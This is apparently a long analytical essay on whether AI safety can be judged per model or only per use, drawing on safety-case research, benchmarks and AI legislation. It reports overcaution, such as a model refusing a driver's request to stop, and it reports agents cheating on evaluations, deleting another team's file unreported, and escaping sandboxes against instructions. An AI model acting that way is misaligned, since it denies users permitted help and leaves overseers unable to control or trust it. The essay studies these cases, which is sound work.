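McDermid and colleagues describe these evaluations as similar in concept to assessing a safety element out of context. The comparison is partly right, because both examine a part separately from the system it will go into. But an evaluation corresponds mainly to the third step of the car industry's procedure, collecting evidence. If nobody has assumed a use, the result has no derived requirement to meet, and the integrator has no assumptions to check.

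A test score is hard to interpret without a requirement. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety targets may allow one dangerous failure in a million operations, or fewer, while evaluations of language models show jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) succeeding tens of percent of the time. They add that whether this rate is acceptable depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks largely leave out, even though the rate looks very far from acceptable. A high jailbreak rate is a serious problem for a public chatbot but hardly matters for a model that sorts a company's own invoices and never receives text from a stranger.

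Sometimes the safety requirement is well defined, and the difficulty is that the model fails to meet it. Adler and Klaes note that the strictest grade of industrial safety function should fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. They write that models trained for common classification tasks generally err once in every 10 to 1,000 times.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream work could still give integrators a useful catalogue of the general ways in which models go wrong. One of these is distributional shift, where a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. The builders of a self-driving car could use this entry to ask whether moving from French to German roads would lead the car onto a dangerous path, and then whether the signs differ in meaning or size. McDermid and colleagues admit that the suggestion is speculative, but engineers already do something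 similar when they assess a chemical plant by asking what would happen if each flow were missing, too large or of the wrong substance.

The same research group has also proposed a way to combine upstream and downstream evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the safety case for an AI product into modules, each with its own argument.

- The ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness.
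- The system argument covers the whole product and its surroundings, including the hazards and the human oversight.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model shows that a model trained for one job, such as recognising pedestrians, meets the requirements that the system places on it.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the guardrails against them, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming.

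Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that its developers created without explicitly considering the final system. Their definition is close to that of a safety element out of context, except that the car supplier has to assume a final system and the model's developer doesn't have to.

Modules are useful because different people can write and check them. A developer could argue once that its model does not help novices make weapons, and a hundred integrators could refer to that argument. But a hospital could not use it to show that the model reads prescription doses correctly. The hospital has to derive that requirement from its own system and find its own evidence that the model meets it, so the module that is easiest to reuse covers the least of what the hospital needs.

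Even the argument for the general-purpose model assumes a use. One capability that Google DeepMind watches for is significantly helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. Habli and colleagues remark that this treats the model as a publicly accessible source of knowledge or a search tool. A claim about the capability therefore assumes a user, a purpose and a role for the model, even though it names no product.

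Assessing modules separately can also miss weaknesses that they share. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. If an integrator uses one model to check another's answers, both may miss the same errors even though the separate argument for each model looks sound.

### A language model in a car

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a car maker tries to use a general-purpose model as a component. One of its four authors works at Jaguar Land Rover. Car makers are used to tracking a machine-learning component through its whole development, from data collection to final tests, and may require suppliers to follow good practice at each stage. But the buyer of a closed language model has no control over the data or training and sees very little of the technical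 specification.

The remaining options are to choose between models, test them in the car, monitor their output and give them written instructions. Feakins and colleagues think monitoring and instructions have shown some early success elsewhere, but nobody has established that they are adequate for controlling a vehicle.

The standards do not fill this gap. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has chapters on deriving safety requirements for AI, on data and on testing. ISO says it covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning but not the details of particular methods, and already lists it for revision. Feakins and colleagues found that it gives only a few short sections to value alignment, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and with what people expect the system to do. One method it suggests, training the model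 on human preferences, takes resources that usually only the model's developer has.

A second standard, ISO 21448, deals with systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed, and covers delays. But according to Feakins and colleagues, no existing standard includes guidance for engineers on a model that may not keep a continuous picture of the road.

To see whether such problems occur in practice, they tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that uses a language model to turn a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. They spoke 30 requests into a laptop, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park, and repeated the test with four models. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command. A car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons at length before answering, took 105 seconds in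 the worst case.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models issued the command to stop.

Thirty requests are far too few to show how often such failures happen, and Feakins and colleagues claim only that they can happen. The timings will also date quickly, since developers have replaced all four models with newer ones. The refusal is more instructive because developers train chat models to refuse some requests as a safety measure, but in a car a refusal to stop is a hazard. A requirement to obey every request to stop would have caught the problem, but only somebody who knew the model was going into a car would have thought to write it.

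### A benchmark with an assumed use

The closest thing to an out-of-context assessment of language models is the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers that produces standard tests for comparing AI products. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) states that the benchmark does not evaluate the safety of AI models "in general", because safety depends on the context of use. The critics give the same reason.

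Vidgen and colleagues responded by specifying one use for version 0.5, in which an adult in Western Europe or North America chats in English with a general-purpose assistant. They also described three user personas: a typical adult with no harmful intent; someone who wants to hurt somebody but knows little about how to do it and nothing about how to trick a model; and someone at risk of suicide or self-harm who is equally unsophisticated. From these assumptions they wrote 43,090 test prompts for seven categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons. They left six more categories, including specialised advice and elections, for later versions.

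The limits on the result are unusually explicit. Doing well as a general assistant does not show that a model is fit for financial advice, therapy or customer service. Anyone who adds a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) to a tested model must present the combination as untested. Version 0.5 was only a trial, and Vidgen and colleagues asked people not to use it to judge the safety of real products.

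They do regard the benchmark as a minimum standard across many uses, because hardly any use requires a model to justify violence or to help someone find images of child abuse. For hazards of this kind, the supplier doesn't need to know much about the final product.

MLCommons calls the full version AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a benchmark of "AI-product risk and reliability", although MLCommons still describes its results as safety grades. The results page, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, describes the assumed use in one sentence, in which a naive or moderately knowledgeable user who intends to harm others or themselves exchanges text in English with a general-purpose chat model. The description no longer includes the typical adult from version 0.5. The page also distinguishes bare models from AI systems, which may include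 filters and other guardrails. A trial version in Chinese has its own assumed use.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that version 1.1 covers 12 hazard categories and tests only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. The benchmark therefore leaves out harms, such as bias, that develop over a longer conversation or repeated use.

The grades are mostly relative. MLCommons counts the replies that violate its rules and compares the number with that of a reference system. A model with between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference gets a "Good", which MLCommons describes as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art. A model with fewer than half as many gets a "Very Good", one with more than 1.5 times as many gets a "Fair", and one with more than three times as many gets a "Poor". Only the highest grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit,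 which is under 0.1% violating replies. If MLCommons changed to a much safer reference system, an unchanged model could fall from "Good" to "Fair".

When MLCommons rated GPT-4o "Good" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "Very Good", it was reporting how often each gave a forbidden reply to a fixed kind of provocative prompt, compared with another product. This is a clear and testable finding about a general-purpose model, but it is not the probability that the model will harm someone, because most users don't send such prompts and a forbidden reply may not lead to harm.

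A buyer can also learn little from the grade about how a model handles skilled attackers, because the assumed use excludes them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, but that safety fell for every model tested when the prompts included jailbreak attempts. The two results are consistent because they concern different users. If a buyer expects determined attackers, the assumption behind the grade doesn't hold, and the buyer should treat the grade the way the owner of the larger wheel loader treats the guarantee about the arm.

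### Where the method breaks down

The car industry's procedure depends on the supplier being able to think through the uses of a part. For the pancake motor, the supplier had to consider only a handful of layouts, and even that was harder than analysing one car. A language model has too many possible uses to list, and they differ much more than the layouts do. A requirement that suits one use may be dangerous in another, as the refusal in Talk2Drive shows. A developer can declare a class of uses, as MLCommons did with an adult chatting with a model, but to derive requirements it still has to work out what could go wrong within that class. The wider the class, the more of those hazards the developer will miss.

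A developer can derive a requirement without knowing the product only when the harm is unacceptable in nearly every use and looks much the same in all of them. This is why the general-purpose module of Habli and colleagues deals mainly with dangerous capabilities.

The other, less fundamental obstacle is that few developers publish assumptions that an integrator could check. They publish test scores and rules about what customers may do with a model, but neither serves as an assumption of use. A usable one might be that the model extracts doses correctly from typed English prescriptions in 999 cases out of 1,000, provided the text is under a page long and the customer has not changed the standing instructions. A hospital could compare those conditions with its own prescriptions. A developer could test and publish a few dozen such claims for the model's most common uses, though it would have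 to repeat the work whenever it changed the model.

Without such claims, the integrator must rely on a part that nobody has vouched for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example safety case for a firm called RobotCorp, which uses an AI agent to write code. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as the firm has configured it, including the agent's permissions and the oversight of its work. The safety case lists the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent separately, alongside the internet and the law, as something it relies on but does not assure.

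## How far a model's behaviour carries over from one use to another

A developer who tests a model in one setting and makes a claim about others assumes that the model will behave similarly in all of them. If behaviour changed completely with every new user or task, nobody could say anything useful about a model before knowing its use. The critics would then be right in practice, even though "safe" has a meaning. But if some traits persist across uses, a buyer has good reason to ask about them beforehand. The evidence on this differs for what a model can do, what it tends to do and what it refuses to do.

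### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capabilities informally as what a model can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard formula from the theory of exams:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

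Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. The function σ turns any number into a probability. More ability never lowers the chance of success.

A propensity is different because a model can have too much of it or too little. Each task therefore has an ideal band, with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

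P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option pays the most on average, but a model that is too cautious takes the first and one that is too risk-seeking takes the third.

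A tendency can therefore carry over unchanged from one use to another and still be useful in the first but a fault in the second. A model that readily admits ignorance is a good choice for a pharmacy but would be tiresome in a brainstorming session.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in twelve language models: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They gave each model about 250 easy multiple-choice questions per propensity, first without a system prompt and then with seven different ones, which pushed the model towards one extreme or the other by varying amounts. On a scale where the prompts ran from −3 to +3, the models scored quite differently without a system prompt. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is extremely risk-seeking, while a small DeepSeek model scored 1.10.

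The system prompts easily overrode most of these defaults. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the prompted tendency and the measured one was at least 0.9. One exception was the introversion of Nvidia's Nemotron model, which hardly responded to the prompts (a correlation of 0.12). So although a default propensity is a fact about the model, it is often a weak guide to the behaviour of a product whose builder has written new instructions.

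Knowing a model's propensities also improved prediction only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, first from the capabilities each question required and then from the propensities as well. They scored the program by how often it ranked a success above a failure, where guessing would score 0.5. On benchmarks the program had not seen, adding propensities raised the score by 0.019. The gain is statistically significant but small, perhaps because propensities matter less on exam-style questions like these than in long tasks.

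Capabilities seem to carry over better, though not perfectly. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to give someone a true or false belief, in settings that included a government building, a hotel and a wedding reception. The standard deviation of pass rates across settings was about six percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1, about five for GPT-5 and about one for people. A buyer who knew a model's pass rate in the hotel setting would have had a fair idea of its rate in the wedding setting.

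### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that models have general tendencies comes from experiments in which changing one behaviour also changed others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment, in which the training material presented the same insecure code as exercises for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The models had apparently learned from the purpose of the code as well as from the code itself.

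The 2026 paper also looked for a cause inside the network. It identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, a "persona subspace", that existed before the harmful training and was common to four unrelated subjects. Harmful training alone produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but the rate fell to zero when the experimenters removed the activity along these directions throughout training. The more of this activity they added to a model that had received no harmful training, the more often it gave misaligned answers, up to 45.4% of the time.

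The experimenters changed only the network and its internal activity, and behaviour changed across many topics. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that no interesting part of safety is a property of the model. Part of the disposition to misbehave is intrinsic to the model, in the sense philosophers use when they discuss fragility.

The effect also occurs outside code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The experimenters then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. Its honesty score rose to between 75% and 79%, well above its original level, but the share of misaligned answers fell only to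 between 21% and 24%. Honesty and good conduct in general are evidently related but separate tendencies, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

Cheating can spread in a similar way. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how people score a task instead of doing the task properly. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 varied tasks and found that training a model to cheat where little was at stake made it cheat on high-stakes tasks it had not seen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

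These results affect how people should test models. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a general-purpose model to recommend investments, and some of the training examples are reckless. If the bank checks only the investment advice, it will miss any change in how the model responds to a customer who mentions a quarrel with a spouse. Dobbe's method of setting requirements for each system would catch the problem only if somebody thought to write a requirement about the model's behaviour outside its intended job.

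Emergent misalignment is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the same narrow training did more damage on some test questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions would be worse affected from the model's internal response to each one before the training. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting behaviour in a new setting, although the method requires access to the model's internals.

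The percentages are less reliable than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of emergent misalignment changed substantially when researchers used a different judge to score the same answers, or moved the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. The usual measure also does not distinguish a malicious model from one that training has only made worse at answering. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, compares each harmful training set with a harmless counterpart, and also reports capability and refusals. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

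### Whether models keep their rank

A buyer choosing between ready-made models needs to know whether one behaves better than another across many tasks. The most current figures are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's cheating benchmark covers 20 models acting as agents, meaning they carry out tasks with tools rather than only answering questions. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

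*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Models differed greatly in how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All of them faced the same scenarios, so differences in context cannot explain the gap.

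The models' ranking could still change from scenario to scenario, but the averages limit how much. Across the 25 scenarios, the cheating rates of GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, must add up to 20 percentage points, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst, to 1,570. No scenario can contribute more than 100 points to the difference of 1,550, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated more often than GPT-6.2 Astra in at least 16 scenarios, and quite possibly in all 25.

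The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for models with similar scores. Claude Fable 5.2's rates add up to about 103 points, so it could have cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the rest. A company whose work never resembles that scenario might find it as honest as GPT-6.2 Astra. The averages are also imprecise. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place among the better models is uncertain.

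Other tests of cheating give different rankings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted area. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account, gives the cheating rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

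OpenAI's models did worse than Anthropic's in AISI's tests and better in Gray Swan's. The two results are not directly comparable, because the organisations tested different generations of models, and AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. OpenAI may have trained its newer models better, or Gray Swan's tasks may suit them. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

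A model's behaviour also depends heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the evaluator METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. That is almost nine times the rate AISI found for the model's successor on different tasks. In an earlier comparison, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most across the scenarios, often even when its instructions forbade it. But small changes in prompt wording altered the models' behaviour so much that the study called such evaluations noisy and easy to game.

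A model's rank on cheating does not determine its rank on other problems either. Faisal notes that the order changes on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. A buyer who wants an agent to read email from strangers and a buyer who wants one to manage shared storage could reasonably choose different models.

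### Refusals and context

Refusals carry over to new uses less reliably than capabilities do, but they can also carry over to uses where refusing is dangerous. In the Talk2Drive experiment, a model refused to help a driver stop the car because its refusal behaviour from chat had carried over to driving.

People judge the same request very differently depending on the situation. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 450 harmful-looking requests with two contexts, one in which answering would be safe and one in which it would not. The contexts included details such as who was asking and why. About 21 people judged each of the 900 resulting items, whereas most earlier studies used only a handful of judges. Context had a large effect on their verdicts, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

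This supports the critics' premise that the words of a request do not determine whether it is safe to answer. It gives less support to their conclusion, because people could reach a verdict once they had a description of the context, and models often reached the same one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists results for seven models, whose agreement with the human majority ranged from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models diverged from people particularly in safe contexts, where the models were prone to refuse requests that people thought acceptable.

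CASE-Bench makes the problem somewhat easier than it is in practice, because its description of the context is always true, whereas a real attacker can falsely claim to be a teacher. The experiment also measures people's opinions about safety, and people may be wrong about which answers lead to harm.

Training can also weaken a model's refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* summarises earlier research in which fine-tuning made models more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the new training data was small and harmless. Somebody who adapts a model to write product descriptions may therefore lose some of the protection that the original developer tested. The paper distinguishes this from emergent misalignment, in which a model may behave badly towards users who ask for nothing harmful.

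It is less clear what happens to refusals when a chat model becomes an agent. In a month-long public competition that Gray Swan (2025) held with AISI, attackers got past the safeguards on agents about 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. But the competition targeted harmful actions by agents, so it doesn't show whether the same models would have resisted attacks better in ordinary chat. A proper comparison would give the same model the same harmful goal twice, once as a question and once as a task with tools. Without that comparison for a given model, a buyer should not assume that its refusal rate in chat applies to its work as an agent.

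### Tests and real use

For a developer, the most important change of context is from testing to real use. This change is especially problematic when a model can distinguish the two. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test may have a stable disposition, but the evaluator sees only its good behaviour.

Recognising a test can also lead a model to cheat. MIRI describes a case from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark Anthropic was running and then looked for the answers online. A good score obtained this way is weak evidence of the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* makes the same point and reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a fault in the setup.

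Researchers can study this problem by reading what an agent writes as it works. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* gave four models a simple sorting task in 24 versions, which varied the difficulty, the threats and the explicit prohibitions. When the task was impossible, agents often tampered with the evaluation to pass, sometimes while acknowledging that this was dishonest. Claude Opus 4 sometimes commented on whether its situation was a test or real, so the experimenters could compare its cheating in runs it called a test with its cheating in runs it called real.

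The runs are grouped by whether the model mentions a test, and it may do so mainly in the runs that look most artificial or have gone worst. Those features of the runs, rather than the model's belief that it is being tested, could then explain a difference in cheating between the groups. Runs in which the model notices a test but doesn't write that down also end up in the wrong group.

Tests can also miss problems because real tasks last longer than the tests do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. When the company let some staff use the model under monitoring, unwanted behaviour soon appeared that had not shown up in the evaluations before deployment.

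In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's instructions, entries had to be posted on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the contest's instructions. Earlier models had met the same restrictions and given up. They had behaved well partly because they were less persistent, so a test of an older model would have been a poor guide to the new one.

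OpenAI paused access and investigated. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The apparent bad tendency was therefore partly a missing capability, which short tests could not expose. The company also built new evaluations from the incidents and a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, because a sequence of steps can look unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable.

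OpenAI then reran a small set of the cases with the new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. A rerun does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, partly because the model's choices are somewhat random, so a small set of clean reruns is weak evidence by itself.

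OpenAI concludes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. But it also found that models that improved on evaluations built from real incidents behaved more safely in later use. Test results carry over best when the test resembles the work in length as well as in subject.

### When the model chooses the action

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about hidden purposes is much weaker when the harmful choice is the model's own, because a better-behaved model could have acted differently on the same information. The agent that deleted another team's file did not need to guess whether its user was a criminal, and the model that posted to GitHub had an explicit instruction to use only Slack.

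In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, so the case is fairly close to the unprompted harm that one reader of AI Snake Oil thought was a property of the model.

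The surroundings still matter, because the agents could not have attacked anyone without a computer, a connection and a flaw in their isolation. Dobbe and Leveson would rightly want to examine all of these, but a safety engineer also needs to know how hard the model will try to get around its restrictions. Researchers can study that propensity in many settings before a particular customer installs the model.

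Even a very stable propensity is not enough to establish whether a model is safe, because it leaves out the harm and the level of risk. For example, a company might use an agent that cheats in 40 of every 1,000 tasks. In a department where the agent can delete files, one cheat in ten might cause a serious loss, so the company would expect four losses per 1,000 tasks. In another department, where an employee checks every change before it takes effect, one cheat in 1,000 might cause a serious loss. The company would then expect one loss per 25,000 tasks, a risk 100 times lower, even though the agent cheats equally often.

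The number may also go out of date quickly. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) studied groups of language-model agents that could give to one another. In repeated tests, a report about an agent's current partner consistently reduced giving, while a report about somebody else made no difference. But the rate of giving when agents had no information rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the commercial model's name had not changed. The direction of an effect may persist in a model even when the size of the effect changes, so the study gives the model's identity and the date of the run with every level it reports.

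## Defining safety by named catastrophes

In a debate hosted by Shapira, Max Tegmark replied to Dean Ball that a law on powerful AI only has to name the harms that society will not accept, without a general definition of "safe" or any definition of superintelligence. His examples were a system that teaches terrorists to make biological weapons, one that its makers cannot control, and one that overthrows the US government. Under his proposal, a company would have to persuade independent experts that the risk of such outcomes was small enough, and it could choose how to do so.

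Ball had worried that any legal definition of superintelligence would also ban useful systems, such as one that had solved the open problems of mathematics and wrote better code than any person but threatened nobody. Under Tegmark's approach, such a system would be legal as long as its maker could show that it was very unlikely to cause the named outcomes.

Tegmark compared his proposal to the rule for nuclear reactors, which he described as requiring a company to calculate, before it starts building, that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years. The company may use any design that meets the limit. (In the United States, the figure is a regulator's benchmark for damage to the reactor core, not a statutory limit.) A reactor is an easier case than a model because it has one purpose, a fixed site and trained operators, and engineers can study the ways its cooling might fail.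 No developer can yet do a comparable calculation for a general-purpose model, because the evidence is lacking. But it is fairly clear what it would mean for a model to have less than a given chance of helping someone make a biological weapon, so Tegmark's answer meets the complaint that the demand has no meaning.

In the notation R(m, c) < t, Tegmark narrows the harm, lets society choose t, and includes every foreseeable use in the class of contexts. Legislators have been trying to write something similar into law since 2024.

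### California's two attempts

SB 1047, the California bill that Andrew Ng opposed, named four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime for a person
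- any other grave harm of comparable severity

A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable one of these harms.

An early version of the bill exempted a model from most duties if its developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes people might make to the model after release. A capability was hazardous if it made one of the listed harms significantly easier to cause than it would be without such a model. The developer's claim was therefore about a model, not a product, and it was unusually complete because it covered specific harms, a comparison with not having such a model, and a margin of safety. Amendments removed the exemption before the legislature passed the bill.

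Governor Gavin Newsom made an argument much like the critics' when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two, and the California Legislature calls SB 53 "much narrower" in an analysis. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" by four conditions.

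- The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model (a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations) must do one of three things. It must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.
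- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the risk that it will do so must be "foreseeable and material".
- The risk must not come from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, or from lawful activity of the federal government.

A summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the casualty and damage figures and the three causes as alternatives, but the statute requires harm of that size from one of those causes. Its clause on cyberattacks applies only when nobody meaningfully supervises the model. If a gang directs a model step by step in an attack that shuts down several hospitals and kills 60 people, the attack doesn't seem to fit any of the three causes. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for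 such an attack.

Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 also applies to this definition, which doesn't mention the setting in which a model is used. The bigger change is that SB 53 does not forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. Instead, large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results for each new model. Developers must also state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. These statements could serve as assumptions of use, but the law does not require the risk assessment to rely on them.

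SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A court can apply this rule only if such statements can be true or false, so California law treats at least one kind of safety claim about models as meaningful.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's law, and she and the legislature compromised. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027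 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and no longer contains the ban. It adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. If a model leaked a company's secrets and the company's share price collapsed, the investors' losses would not count towards the $1 billion.

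The European Union started from a much wider definition. Its AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition includes no casualty figure or list of causes, and it comes close to the general demand that the critics call incoherent.

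The EU's Code of Practice makes the duty more specific. Its safety and security chapter gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they define levels, decide which are acceptable and give their reasons.

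Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the California and New York definitions and would fit badly into them. If a model gradually shifts the opinions of millions of people, there may be no single incident and no casualties.

### Proposals in Washington

Federal bills have borrowed heavily from California. The July version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds cyber weapons to the first cause, which probably closes the gap for the gang that attacks hospitals. It also refers to help that is "not publicly available" instead of "expert-level" help.

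Unlike the state laws, the July version also sets a standard for how much risk is acceptable. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Tegmark praised drug regulation for making this kind of comparison. But the standard allows more risk when the benefits are greater, unlike a limit on meltdowns, which is the same however much electricity a reactor produces. Two models with the same chance of helping a terrorist could therefore receive opposite verdicts because one is better at medical research.

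In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to legislators. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only for harm on roughly the scale that California uses, and only if the harm came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release.

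Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) adds that the model would have to "imminently risk" the harm. If a model can teach a novice to make a pathogen, but the work would take 18 months, a judge might reasonably decide either way on whether the risk is imminent.

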